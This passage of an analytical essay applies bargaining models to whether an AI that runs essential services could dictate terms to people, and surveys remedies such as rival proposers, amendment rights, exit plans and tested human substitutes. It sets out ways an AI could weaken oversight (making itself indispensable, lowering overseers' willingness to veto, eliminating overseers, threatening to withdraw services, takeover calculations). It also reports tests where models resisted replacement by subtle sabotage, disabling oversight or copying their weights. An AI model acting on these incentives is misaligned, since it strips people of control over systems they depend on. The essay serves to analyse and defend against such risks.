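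Suppose each concession has an even chance of leading to another demand that leaves the council worse off by 30, perhaps over control of hiring once the budget has reached $70 million. The expected loss from giving in is then 30 + 15 + 7.5 and so on, which sums to 60. If refusing would end the demands, giving in now is worthwhile only when *rD* is at least 60. A harm of 60 would have to be certain, and a harm of 300 would need a one-in-five chance instead of one in ten. A council that would have accepted a single demand may therefore refuse it if it expects more.

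A proposer can try to hide the total by asking for a little at a time. If the superintendent asks for another $5 million six times and threatens a harm of 60 each time, a one-in-twelve chance of harm is enough to make each concession look worthwhile. A council that considers each request separately ends up at $70 million. A council that foresees all six requests and expects a refusal to end them would give in only if the chance of harm were at least one half. Refusing is less useful if the superintendent will make the same request again next month.

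The superintendent would often gain from being able to promise to stop, because the council has no reason to give in if the harm may follow anyway. If there is a one-in-ten chance of harm even after the council gives in, a threatened harm of 60 works only when refusing raises that chance to at least six in ten. Schelling noted that such promises can be hard to make, as when a kidnapper would like to release a prisoner but can't be sure the prisoner will stay silent. He described the legal "right" to be sued as valuable because it lets a company make promises that others can rely on.

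A superintendent who expects to make more demands also has a reason to carry out the first threat, because backing down would weaken later ones. Giving in would likewise make later demands harder for the council to refuse. Each side can therefore have a good reason to stand firm over something that isn't worth the fight by itself.

Dahm and Glazer's legislators face a version of this problem, and they can protect themselves if they may have to deal with the proposer for long enough. Suppose they all refuse from the first demand onward, and if one of them votes yes, the others punish that colleague by approving the next harmful plan. Each expects to lose about 33 cents in the final year, when the proposer will leave one of them out. A legislator who votes yes secures a place in the final coalition but loses $1 if there is another vote before then. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if the chance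 of such a vote is at least one in three. They could also end up approving every demand, since each has little reason to refuse if they expect the others to approve.

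## Could an AI that controls the fallback dictate terms to people?

An AI could end up in something like the superintendent's position in two ways. In a switch-off arrangement, the AI proposes what to do, and people either approve or switch it off. In a withdrawal arrangement, the AI runs something people need and could stop running it. Either arrangement can leave people without the AI, through their own decision in the first and the AI's in the second, and the AI needs different things to get its way in each.

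Saying that an AI "wants" something is shorthand here. Mohseni uses "preferences" to mean whatever a system's behavior reliably pursues, and makes no claim about its inner states. The bargaining models require only that these preferences could differ from people's.

### Who holds which power

Suppose an AI runs a town's water, traffic and hospital schedules. Each year it proposes what share of the town's electricity should go to computing for its own purposes. The residents want a share of 10 percent, and the AI wants 50 percent. If the residents refuse the proposal, they switch the AI off and manage without it. Suppose they consider that as bad as a share *D* percentage points above their ideal. They will then accept any share up to 10 + *D* percent.

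| Life without the AI | *D* | Largest share the residents would accept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff take over the same day | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Services run badly | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Water and hospitals often fail | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Water and hospitals stop | 60 | 70 | 50 |

The AI is the proposer, the residents are the responder, and the fallback is life without the AI. The residents can block any proposal in every row, but their veto protects them less as *D* rises. Once *D* reaches 40, the AI has directive power. It doesn't have to threaten anyone, because the residents would be the ones switching it off. The AI's own loss from being switched off doesn't matter, just as the superintendent's dread of a school closure didn't.

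*D* can rise without anyone intending it. The town might close its old control room because nobody uses it, and the engineers who know how to run it might move away. The AI could also propose closing the room. That would save money, so residents who considered only this year's budget would approve it, and next year *D* might be 40 instead of 5. A proposer that doesn't directly control the fallback could therefore worsen it through a series of approved proposals.

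Suppose the town council writes the terms of a withdrawal arrangement, and the AI can only keep working or stop. The AI is now the responder, and stopping is its veto. Like the superintendent who could only refuse the council's offer, it can turn down bad terms but can't choose among better ones.

The AI is much more powerful if it can also make a demand, such as threatening to shut off the water unless it gets 50 percent of the electricity, because it then controls both the offer and the fallback. But as with the superintendent's threat to close the schools, the AI might not carry out its threat, so the residents will accept only up to 10 + *rD*, where *r* is the chance that it would.

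| | Switch-off | Withdrawal | Withdrawal with a demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | The AI | People | The AI |
| Responder | People | The AI | People |
| Fallback | Life without the AI | Life without the service | The present terms, or life without the service if the AI carries out its threat |
| Who can bring it about | People | The AI | The AI |
| The AI's power | Directive, if the fallback is bad enough | Blocking | Directive, if the harm is large enough and people believe the threat |

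### A veto that people no longer use

In the town's worst case, the residents still have a working switch but would approve anything the AI wants. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) distinguishes the capacity to veto, which means that the switch exists and works, from the propensity to veto, which is how likely people are to use it. Clark argues that an AI can gain by lowering propensity while leaving capacity alone.

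Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that overseers will step in, and that the AI would then lose half of what it is trying to achieve. Its expected loss is 5 percent. If it reduces the chance to 1 percent, the expected loss falls to 0.5 percent. It could do this by giving people no reason to intervene, by making itself indispensable (which is the same as raising *D*), or by influencing them, perhaps with the kind of persuasion described earlier. It could also remove the overseers.

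Clark argues that a benevolent goal doesn't remove this incentive, because a goal of human welfare rules out killing the people whose welfare it concerns but doesn't rule out managing them. In the extreme case, people are left with "a veto preserved in form but never exercisable in force".

Whether harm to the overseers would deter the AI depends on how many overseers there are. Suppose 100 people hold the switch in a population of a million, and the AI tries to maximize everyone's total welfare. Even if neutralizing the overseers destroyed all of their welfare, the total would fall by only 0.01 percent, while the AI would gain 4.5 percent by reducing the chance of intervention from 10 percent to 1 percent. On Clark's assumptions, the loss would deter the AI only if at least 4.5 percent of the population held the veto. Clark gives no evidence for one of these assumptions, that the most the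 AI could achieve equals the population's total welfare.

The argument fails on some theories of welfare. If it harms people to live under a power they can't hold to account, then neutralizing the overseers harms the whole million. The argument also fails for an AI that sees its overseers as useful, for example because it is unsure of its goal or expects them to catch its mistakes. Such an AI has a reason to keep their veto working.

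Even where the argument holds, the AI's incentive weakens as the chance of intervention falls. An AI that faces only a 1 percent chance of intervention can gain at most another 0.5 percent, which may not justify the effort. Clark presents this as an incentive rather than a prediction, and acknowledges that researchers dispute how common such settled goals are in real systems.

### Mohseni's model

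Clark's AI wants to be free of interference. Mohseni asks how people and an AI would divide resources, and whether people would end up better off than before AI existed. People and the AI share one unit of resources. The result depends mainly on five quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The AI's independence, *θ* | The fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people |
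| Cost of conflict to people, *δ* | The fraction of their pre-AI welfare that people lose if bargaining fails |
| Cost of conflict to the AI, *γ* | What the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its greatest possible output |
| The AI's bargaining power | How far the agreement favors the AI, from 0 to 1 |
| Alignment, *α* | The weight the AI gives to people's welfare instead of its own goal |

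When the AI's bargaining power is close to 1, the AI is in effect a take-it-or-leave-it proposer. The model also includes the AI's capability, or how much it can achieve per unit of resources.

People's welfare from a share *x* is 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are in their hands. Before AI, people have everything and *s* is 1, so their no-interaction baseline is a welfare of 0.632. If AI triples productivity, people need only a third of the resources to be as well off as before. Their fallback is lower than the baseline if *δ* is above zero, because they can lose things they had before AI, such as land and energy, in a breakdown.

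Proposition 1 concerns an AI that doesn't care about people. If it could produce a share *θ* of its output alone, it will give up at most 1 − *θ* of the resources to keep people's help, because that is all their help is worth to it. People need more than a third of the resources to be better off than they would be without the AI, so a deal that benefits both sides exists only if *θ* is below two-thirds. An AI that could produce half its output alone would give up as much as half the resources, which leaves room for a deal. An AI that could produce 90 percent alone would give up at most a tenth, which is too little for people to accept.

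This condition doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. If an AI becomes a thousand times more capable, it produces a thousand times more with or without people's help, so their help is still worth the same fraction of its output.

People can also get more if they can damage the AI, because the most it will concede rises to 1 − *θ* + *γ*. With *θ* at 0.9 and *γ* at 0.3, that is 40 percent, enough to keep people above their baseline. But the AI would then be better off if people didn't exist, and the protection may not last. If the AI's output grew tenfold and people could still do only the same damage, *γ* would fall to 0.03 and the limit to 13 percent.

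Proposition 2 is closest to the setter model. It implies that an AI with nearly all the bargaining power will leave people with either their fallback or the minimum that keeps them working, whichever is greater. If a breakdown would cost people half their pre-AI welfare, their fallback is a welfare level of 0.316, which is what they get. This takes about 13 percent of the resources, but they would need 33 percent to be as well off as before AI.

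In this case, people end up with half their former welfare even if the AI can produce nothing without them. The AI's dependence on people does set a separate minimum for their welfare, but a low one. If the AI must leave people 5 percent of the resources to keep their labor and institutions going, that share gives them a welfare of 0.139. This minimum matters only when the fallback would leave people even worse off.

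Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. In 62 percent of them, a deal could benefit both sides even if the AI didn't care about people, but bargaining led to such a deal in only 37 percent. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't estimates of how likely each outcome is.

In Proposition 5, people can halt the development of a stronger, more independent AI after a first agreement, and they will do so if they expect the next agreement to leave them worse off. In one of Mohseni's examples, people start with all the resources and a welfare of 0.95. Later, when resources are more productive, 30 percent of them would give people the same welfare and leave 70 percent for the AI, so both sides could gain from going ahead. But if the AI will then be fully independent and have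 all the bargaining power, people can expect a welfare of only about 0.13, so they halt. A promise that the AI couldn't break would solve this problem.

More alignment doesn't always help here. In the same example, people call a halt that is bad for both sides in 65 percent of the possible later situations if the AI doesn't care about them at all, and in 86 percent if its alignment is 0.8. A moderately aligned AI gives people a better first agreement, so they have more to lose by continuing. These halts disappear once alignment reaches 0.998.

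All these propositions are theorems, so they follow from the model's assumptions. Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will become more independent, gain bargaining power, be harder for people to damage, and be able to inflict greater losses on people in a conflict. If people keep finding new tasks that AI needs them for, its independence might never get close to 1. The model also mostly treats humanity as a single party and AI as another.

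A further claim is that an independent AI would have to be almost perfectly aligned to leave people as well off as before. This claim depends on the additional assumption that the AI's use for extra resources grows without limit compared with people's. When Mohseni ran the same combinations without this assumption, none of them required near-perfect alignment.

### When the two sides fail to agree

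Even if an AI dictates the terms, the result is still an agreement. People and an AI might instead fail to agree, which could leave both worse off. Goldstein (2025) examines this possibility in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, using a standard model of why wars happen.

Suppose people and an AI each have an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20 percent of the resources they are fighting over. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each side between 40 and 60 percent. Now suppose each side believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning. Each expects 56 percent from a war, and no division can give both sides that much.

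Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreements. It is hard to estimate an AI's chance of victory from its benchmark scores, and researchers have little insight into how AI systems will pursue their goals. There have also been no wars between people and AIs to learn from. People who are sure that an AI will always obey may see no need to bargain with it. In the town, they might refuse a demand because they don't believe the AI can stop the water.

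Even with perfect information, the two sides may fight if one is gaining power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the resources are worth 1 unit a year for ten years and that a war would destroy a fifth of them. People have a 50 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 10 percent chance in any later year. Fighting now would give them 4 units on average, half of the 8 that survive. If they make peace, the AI could offer them everything in the first year, but after that it would have to leave them only 0.08 a year. That adds up to 1.72 units, so people would fight now, although peace would preserve all 10 units.

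This is the same problem as in Mohseni's Proposition 5, with a war in place of a halt. Goldstein points out that some of the likely disputes are about power itself. An AI that agrees to an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, and so do people who allow an AI to improve itself. Compromise on either issue is hard because even a partial concession shifts some power.

A conflict might also be hard to contain. Human enemies sometimes restrain a war by sparing cities or stopping at a border, because each side expects the other to recognize the same limit. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so the two sides would have fewer such limits to agree on.

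### What an AI would need to dictate terms

Judging by these models, an AI can dictate terms to people only under five conditions. The AI needs sole control of the offer, and the fallback has to be much worse for people than for the AI. If the AI must bring about the fallback itself, people also have to believe that it would do so. They must have no time to build a substitute, and they must be able to deliver what the AI demands. AI systems acting for themselves did not meet all of these conditions in 2026.

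AI systems are furthest from having sole control of the offer. Salib and Goldstein explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that the law treats an AI as property, so its owner may modify, restrict or delete it. Several companies also compete to build the most capable systems, and in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to remain widely available. A town that could hire another AI next week would have less to fear from losing its current one.

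Competition among AIs helps people less if the AIs no longer need them. In Mohseni's model, AIs that bid against each other for people's help offer them at most 1 − *θ* of the resources, which is half when *θ* is 0.5 but a tenth when it is 0.9. Copies of one model, or several models run by one company, might also bargain as a single party.

The evidence on the fallback favors people for now. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the speed of human and organizational change limits AI's effects more than its capabilities do. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. If this argument is right, most institutions will come to depend on AI gradually and will keep other ways of working for some time. Slow change could hurt people later, though, because an institution that had given up its old methods would need a long time to restore them.

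An AI currently has far more to lose than people do if negotiations break down. Salib and Goldstein note that people own all the computers. Those computers need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and people run the power stations and chip factories. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it was retiring GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, and it didn't need the models' agreement to do so.

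Mohseni mentions two developments that would end this dependence: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can supply computing without human help at any stage. AI has made rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between progress on those tasks and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. But even an AI that did excellent research would need people to keep its power on. Mohseni doesn't estimate *θ* for any existing system, so we can't use the model to determine how close AI is to the two-thirds limit in the example.

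An AI's dependence on people protects them less in a switch-off arrangement, because there the AI has no threat to carry out. A town could therefore approve a bad proposal from an AI even if the AI would stop working within a day without the town's electricity.

AI systems also depend on some people much more than on others. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only its fallback, however much the AI needs the product. Competition among these groups has the same effect as competition among voters to join a proposer's coalition.

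Evidence on credible threats comes mainly from tests. Salib and Goldstein cite studies in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that they would be replaced by systems with different goals. Some models made deliberate subtle mistakes, tried to disable oversight, or copied what they took to be their own weights (the numbers that define a model) to another server. These results show that models can resist replacement under some conditions, but not that a model would stop a useful service to win a concession or that it could survive its owner's response.

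An AI might be able to commit itself to a threat in a way that a person can't, by changing its own code so that it must carry the threat out. Such a commitment would help a bargainer in Schelling's account, but people who can't tell what a system will do can't easily check that it has bound itself. They would have the same difficulty checking a promise not to make further demands.

An AI can threaten less harm if people can replace it quickly. Suppose a year without the AI would be as bad for the town as conceding 40 percentage points, but the town could restore its old systems in three months. The expected harm is then 10 points, and the most the residents would concede falls from 50 percent to 20 percent. This assumes that the harm is spread evenly over the year. If the town had no water for those three months, the harm would be far greater than 10 points.

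Finally, people can deliver some concessions much more easily than others. An AI can use electricity as soon as people supply it, but to get legal rights it needs the agreement of legislators and courts, who may not be the people it has power over. Similarly, Britain and France could restore the sanctions on Iran but couldn't make Iran cooperate with inspectors.

Salib and Goldstein explain that under present law, an AI can't enforce a contract, and its owner can take whatever it earns. People therefore can't easily convince an AI that they will keep a promise to deliver something later. This makes threats less useful to an AI for getting lasting concessions, but gives it a reason to demand things that people can't take back, such as a copy of itself on a computer they don't control.

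A company that controls an AI may meet more of these conditions than the AI does. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, and rejects the idea that it is a separate species. On the paper's view, the party that might dictate terms is a supplier. A supplier can set a price, decline to renew a contract and enforce payment in court. Its main weakness is that customers may have other suppliers.

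Mohseni gives an example in which 5 percent of people control the computing that an AI needs. Those 5 percent stay above their pre-AI welfare until *θ* exceeds 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about them at all. The other 95 percent have less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown, so they need the AI's alignment to be at least 0.81 when *θ* is only 0.5. Their welfare may then depend on how the 5 percent treat them.

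### Reasons to expect better terms

An AI that could harm people might have no reason to. Mohseni discusses Matthew Barnett's 2024 argument that an AI which no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. If it can get what it wants without taking anything of theirs, a failed negotiation leaves people at their baseline, where they were before AI. Mohseni agrees that *δ* is zero in that case.

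The disagreement is about whether an AI would want what people have. *δ* can be positive without a war, because an AI that outbids people for land, energy and materials also leaves them with less. How much it would bid depends on its goals. If it can satisfy them with a limited amount of resources, a rich economy could support people without taking much from the AI. An AI with an open-ended goal can always use more. Mohseni finds that if people care about being able to correct the AI as well as about what they consume, some alignment is necessary even if the AI's goals are limited.

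Salib and Goldstein are hopeful about trade. They begin with a game in which people and AIs each choose to attack or ignore the other. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets zero. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would do better if neither did.

One proposed remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI might agree to design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the agreement. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, which is more than the 5,000 from a successful attack, so neither side wants to end the relationship.

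This calculation treats a distant trade as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein suggest that if later trades are worth less, the two sides would need more of them, but that isn't always enough. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. The argument works in their example if the drop per trade is less than 0.06 percent, which is plausible when trades are very frequent.

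They also cite evidence that trade discourages violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is about whether people fight, and the stronger side can still dictate the terms of a peaceful agreement. Trade may even strengthen a threat to withdraw. People who come to rely on an AI's medicines lose more if it stops making them, which raises *D*.

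Salib and Goldstein expect trade to remain worthwhile long after AI is better than people at every task, because an AI might still gain by leaving some work to people and using its own time for something more valuable. Mohseni accepts that this would keep *θ* below 1 but argues that it isn't enough. If people add 10 percent to what an AI can produce, their contribution is worth less than the third of resources they need in the earlier example.

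Of these two reasons for optimism, Barnett's argument works best for an AI that needs nothing from people and wants little, while the case for trade works best for an AI that still needs people. Both are harder to apply to an AI that needs little from people but wants a great deal of what they have.

### An AI that doesn't need to bargain

An AI that could cut off a country's water and power might be strong enough to take what it wants without making an offer. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) compares the value to an AI of staying under human control with that of seizing control. In the main example, the AI gains 1 unit in each period, values each period 1 percent less than the one before, and faces a 1 percent chance per period that people will switch it off for good.

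If the AI stays under human control, it can expect to gain about 50 units. Seizing control would gain it 99 units minus any losses from the takeover, so a takeover is better for it if those losses are below about 49. If people would never switch it off, staying under their control would be worth 100 units, and the AI would have no reason to seize control. In this model, the danger comes from the veto, which also gives Clark's AI a reason to manage its overseers.

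Saklakov's assumption that a takeover always succeeds makes a large difference. If a failed attempt ended in permanent shutdown, the AI would need about a 51 percent chance of success even with a takeover cost of zero, and a 71 percent chance with a cost of 20 units.

Even an AI that was sure to win could gain from a bargain if a takeover would be destructive. Suppose a takeover would destroy 5 percent of what the AI could otherwise produce. The AI would then prefer any reliable agreement that left people with less than 5 percent of the resources. People would accept such an agreement if they would otherwise lose everything, but they would be far worse off than before. The most the AI would offer approaches zero as the share destroyed does.

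The objection is therefore right about an AI that can easily take everything and needs nothing from people. Goldstein compares this case to people stepping on anthills, and Salib and Goldstein leave such systems out of their analysis. An AI has more reason to make demands when force would take a lot of resources or destroy what it wants. For instance, it might need engineers to keep power stations running, and seizing the stations would not make the engineers come to work.

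## Ways to weaken a sole proposer

With a fallback of $10 million, the superintendent could get $70 million from a council that wanted to spend $40 million. This was possible only because no one else could propose a budget, the council could not amend the proposal, and the fallback was bad for the council. Changing any one of these conditions can lower the budget, and similar changes could limit an AI that still had a reason to bargain.

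### Rivals with different aims

Suppose a taxpayers' association, which wants to spend $20 million, may also submit a budget. The council picks whichever proposal it likes better, or keeps the fallback. If the superintendent asks for $70 million, the association wins by proposing 20, which is closer to the council's ideal of 40. The superintendent would do better to ask for 59, which beats 20, but the association could then win with 22. Each has a reason to move closer to the council's ideal than the other until both propose 40.

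The fallback no longer matters, and the council would get 40 even if refusing both budgets closed the schools, because it can turn down one proposer and accept the other's budget. Duggan and Fey (2004), in *Electoral Competition with Policy-Motivated Candidates*, explain that Calvert proved in 1985 that two election candidates who care only about policy converge in this way. They add that the candidates' positions move apart again when the candidates are unsure how people will vote. When a divided electorate decides three or more issues at once, a stable pair of proposals almost never exists.

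A rival with similar aims helps much less. If the second proposer wants 55, it can ask for 55 and win. The superintendent could beat that only by asking for less, which would be worse for the superintendent than accepting 55. A rival who also wanted 70 would make no difference, even if the two had not coordinated.

Rivals on opposite sides have little reason to collude, since any change between 20 and 70 that helps one hurts the other. Collusion is a greater danger when rivals want the same thing from the responder, such as a high price. Two builders bidding for a new school might undercut each other until neither made much profit, or they might agree to take turns winning contracts and charge the most the town would pay.

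A committee can also let any member propose. Gersbach (2025), in *Propose or Vote*, suggests that each member choose between making a proposal and voting. In the five-voter town, the voter who wants 5 could propose it while the others kept their votes. The voter who wants 9 would gain nothing by proposing 9, because 9 would lose to 5.

With an even number of members, extreme proposals can survive. Suppose four members want 2, 3, 9 and 10, and the members who want 2 and 10 propose those amounts. The other two split their votes, and a coin toss decides. The member who wants 3 could offer a compromise, but would have to give up their vote, which would leave the member who wants 9 to decide alone. Gersbach's solution is to add an artificial voter to make the number odd, and to hold a series of elimination votes. He knows of no institution that uses this procedure.

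### Competition among AIs

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that competition can also discipline AI systems that give advice. In its example, a doctor can consult several systems, each sponsored by a different drug company. Every system favors good treatment but also favors its sponsor's drugs. These biases cancel out, so the average of the systems' aims matches the doctor's.

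In one version of the model, the doctor evaluates all the systems and then signs a contract with the most useful one. The doctor ends up about as well off as with a perfectly aligned system. Any system could win the contract by giving the best possible advice. If the doctor were getting anything worse, a switch to the best advice would benefit the systems on average, so at least one would gain by making it.

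The budget example has the same structure, since 40 lies between 20 and 70 but not between 55 and 70. No single system has to be aligned with the user, but the result fails if all of them are biased in the same direction. Collina and colleagues tested whether a good mix exists by having a language model rate films under 100 variations of a prompt. Measured against average human ratings, the best weighted mix had over 70 percent less error than the best single variation, but a simple average did worse than that variation. Systems from different companies may have more varied biases than these prompt variations, or they may share many biases because the companies use similar data and methods.

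The model covers advice, which the doctor is free to ignore, but not an AI that runs a town's services and wants electricity for itself. Two such AIs would undercut each other if each wanted the electricity for its own use, because the loser would get none. Two copies of the same AI might not care which of them got it, and both would then ask for 50 percent.

### Letting others amend the offer

If the council could amend the superintendent's budget, it would replace 70 with 40. With a fallback of 10, the superintendent would still submit a budget, because the superintendent also prefers 40 to 10. With a fallback of 50, the superintendent would submit nothing. The council's right to amend therefore removes the superintendent's directive power but not the power to block.

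Amendments are less straightforward when members of a legislature compete for shares of a fixed sum. In the standard model, Baron and Ferejohn's from 1989, a lottery picks one member to propose a division, which needs a majority to pass. Under a closed rule, the members vote on it immediately, and if it fails, there is another lottery and less money to divide. Under an open rule, the lottery picks a second member, who can send the proposal to a vote or offer an amendment.

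Suppose five members divide $25, which shrinks by a fifth after each delay. Under the closed rule, a member who votes no can expect a fifth of the remaining $20, or $4. The proposer therefore gives $4 each to two members, gives the other two nothing and keeps $17. Under the open rule, one of the two members offered nothing might be picked next and amend the proposal. The proposer has to share more or risk a delay, so Baron and Ferejohn predicted that open rules would weaken proposers but slow decisions.

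In *Bargaining in Legislatures* (2002), Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer had students play this game. Proposers whose offers passed kept an average of $8.30 under the closed rule and $6.21 under the open rule. In the last five of the 15 rounds, 65 percent of closed-rule proposals left two members with almost nothing, compared with 4 percent of open-rule proposals. But 14 of 55 open-rule decisions took more than one attempt, compared with 2 of 55 under the closed rule.

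The right to amend thus cost proposers about $2, much less than the gap between the predicted $17 and the $8.30 they kept. Voters' resistance explains only part of that gap, because voters nearly always accepted $5 or more. A closed-rule proposer could have paid two members $5 each and kept $15.

Recent theory is less favorable to open rules. Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, point out that a member who would have amended a proposal may still vote for it to avoid further delay. A proposer can therefore offer a few members enough to discourage them from amending and rely on others to vote yes for less. They find that delays can be longer and shares less equal than Baron and Ferejohn predicted, and that in some cases every member can expect to do better under a closed rule. Delay and inequality are both smaller problems in small groups, so they suggest that a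 representative committee settle the division under an open rule and send it to the full legislature for a single yes-or-no vote.

A right to amend an AI's proposals is only as useful as people's ability to write a workable alternative. Residents could easily change the AI's share of the electricity from 50 percent to 10 percent, but they might not be able to change its hospital schedule without causing problems they couldn't foresee. The AI could still refuse the amended terms if it were able to stop working.

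### When requiring more votes backfires

Requiring more votes usually forces a proposer to satisfy less eager voters. Evdokimov (2022), in *The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining*, shows that a stricter rule can instead help a proposer who is unsure what voters want and can make a second offer if the first fails.

Suppose two voters face a fallback budget of zero. In a good year their ideal budgets are 50 and 48, and in a bad year 20 and 5. Only the voters know which kind of year it is, and they don't mind waiting. The proposer opens with a budget that will pass only in a good year. If it fails, the proposer infers that the year is bad and proposes the largest budget that can pass in a bad year.

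If one vote is enough, the second offer is 40. In a good year, the voter who wants 50 will accept up to 60 now, because 60 is no further from 50 than 40 is. If both must agree, the second offer is only 10, and the voter who wants 48 will accept up to 86 now, because 86 is no further from 48 than 10 is. The stricter rule raises the good-year budget from 60 to 86 because the low second offer works like a bad fallback. It also lowers the bad-year budget from 40 to 10, so the average budget rises if good years are more than about 54 percent likely.

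Evdokimov suggests that states requiring a 60 percent vote for school budgets may therefore have larger budgets than states requiring a simple majority, but does not test this.

### Offering a range

A proposer who is unsure what the responder will accept may do better by offering a choice. In the earlier example, the fallback is zero, the superintendent wants $100 million, and the council's ideal is $25 million if it is tough and $60 million if it is moderate. The table shows the results in millions of dollars, assuming a 30 percent chance that the council is tough.

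| Offer | Budget with a tough council | Budget with a moderate council | Average budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 only | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 only | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| A choice of 20 or 100 | 20 | 100 | 76 |

A moderate council's ideal is 40 away from both 20 and 100, and the table assumes the council breaks the tie in the superintendent's favor. Offering both 20 and 100 gets the superintendent an average of $6 million more than offering only 100. It also leaves a tough council much closer to its ideal.

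Kartik and colleagues worked out the best range for the superintendent to offer when the council's ideal could be anywhere along the line. A range from 60 to 100 is always better for the superintendent than a single offer of 60, because a council that wants 80 will choose 80. Extending the range downward prevents some refusals, but it also lets some councils choose less than they would otherwise have accepted. If low ideals are more likely than high ones, or the superintendent is sufficiently averse to risk, the best range runs from the fallback to 100. Any council whose ideal lies in that range gets what it wants, even though only the superintendent may make proposals.

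This generosity disappears when the fallback is bad enough. A superintendent who knew that even the least eager council wanted 20 would do better to offer a range starting at 40 than one starting at zero. The superintendent also offers a narrower range when the council is more likely to want a large budget. An AI that could predict people's limits accurately would have no reason to offer them a choice, so people would have to require it to offer one.

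Some institutions require the proposer to offer a choice. US federal personnel officials, for example, long had to give a hiring manager three candidates. Ali and colleagues show that such a rule can backfire when the responder may be unable to judge the options. In their earlier example, a responder who can never judge an offer accepts blindly if the proposer has up to three options. If the proposer must put forward two, the responder can safely pick one at random when the proposer has up to six options.

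The result changes when the responder has a one-in-four chance of being able to judge the options and there are at least eight options. A proposer limited to one offer has to choose between pleasing an informed responder and exploiting an uninformed one. With two offers, it can pair an option that benefits both sides with one that benefits only itself. An uninformed responder refuses both, because picking blindly is too risky. The chance of agreement falls from about a third to a quarter.

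This hurts the proposer most. The responder still gains on average, because it can take the good option when it is informed. When there are a great many options, the proposer would have to put forward at least 37 percent of them to get an uninformed responder to accept. A town that asked its AI for two plans out of thousands might therefore get one it could accept and one it should avoid, and would need an expert to tell them apart.

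### A substitute that nobody uses

A working substitute can be valuable even if nobody ever uses it. In the town from the previous section, the AI wants 50 percent of the electricity and the residents want it to have 10 percent. The AI gets the full 50 percent if losing it would be as bad for the residents as giving up another 40 points, but only 15 percent if staff could take over the same day. A trained crew might therefore save the residents 35 points every year without ever running anything, and it is worth keeping as long as its upkeep costs them less than that.

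The crew might still look idle to an accountant, and the AI could truthfully report that the town had not needed it for years. The AI also has to know that the crew could do the job. If it doubted this, it would ask for 50 percent, and the residents would have to refuse and rely on the crew.

A town that pays for a mediocre substitute may gain nothing from it. Suppose losing the AI would at first be as bad for the residents as giving up 60 points, and a partly trained crew reduces this to 45. The residents would then accept as much as 55 percent, so the AI would still get the 50 percent it wants. The outcome changes only if the crew improves enough to bring the figure below 40.

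Lawmakers can also improve the fallback directly, as Oregon did with its safety net and the European Union did when it reversed the default for Russia's frozen assets.

### Exit plans and the right to switch

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to prepare for the loss of a technology supplier. When a technology service supports a critical or important function, Article 28 requires the firm to be able to leave the contract without disrupting its business and to have a documented and tested exit plan. The firm must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the work to another supplier or do it in-house. Article 30 requires contracts for these services to include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service, which makes a sudden withdrawal less useful as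 a threat.

The act's definition of technology services is broad enough to cover an AI system that a bank rents to screen payments. But the act applies only to the financial sector, so it wouldn't help a town whose AI runs the water supply.

The EU Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, gives customers in any sector the right to switch cloud services. As adopted in 2023, it limits the notice a customer must give to two months. The switch should then normally take no more than 30 days, or up to seven months if 30 days isn't technically feasible. From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge for switching. These rules can apply to AI used through the cloud. A customer may take its own data, including inputs and outputs, but has no right to take the provider's protected assets, which would normally include the model. The customer also has to find another service that can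 do the work.

By December 2026, both laws had applied for less than two years, too short a time to judge them by how firms cope when a major supplier fails. Google, Amazon and Microsoft responded to the Data Act before it applied, dropping their data-transfer fees in 2024 for customers leaving their clouds. Lower fees make leaving cheaper, but a bank could still find that its replacement service didn't work.

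Substitutes may also share a weakness. Two AI products with different names may run on the same model or in the same data center, so both could stop at once. Article 29 of the financial act requires firms to consider, before signing a contract, whether a supplier would be hard to replace and how much they already rely on it. But many firms may plan to move to the same alternative, which might not have the capacity to serve them all. In November 2025, European supervisors named 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

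These laws put duties on companies, which have assets and can be fined. An AI acting against its owner's wishes might ignore a contractual transition period. A tested substitute would still help if the AI couldn't disable it.

### Who controls what the AI needs

People have less bargaining power when they compete with each other. Suppose an AI would lose 100 units without skilled engineers, and any of ten towns would supply them for as little as 5 units. If only one town could supply them, it could demand almost 100. With ten, the towns would underbid each other until the price fell to 5.

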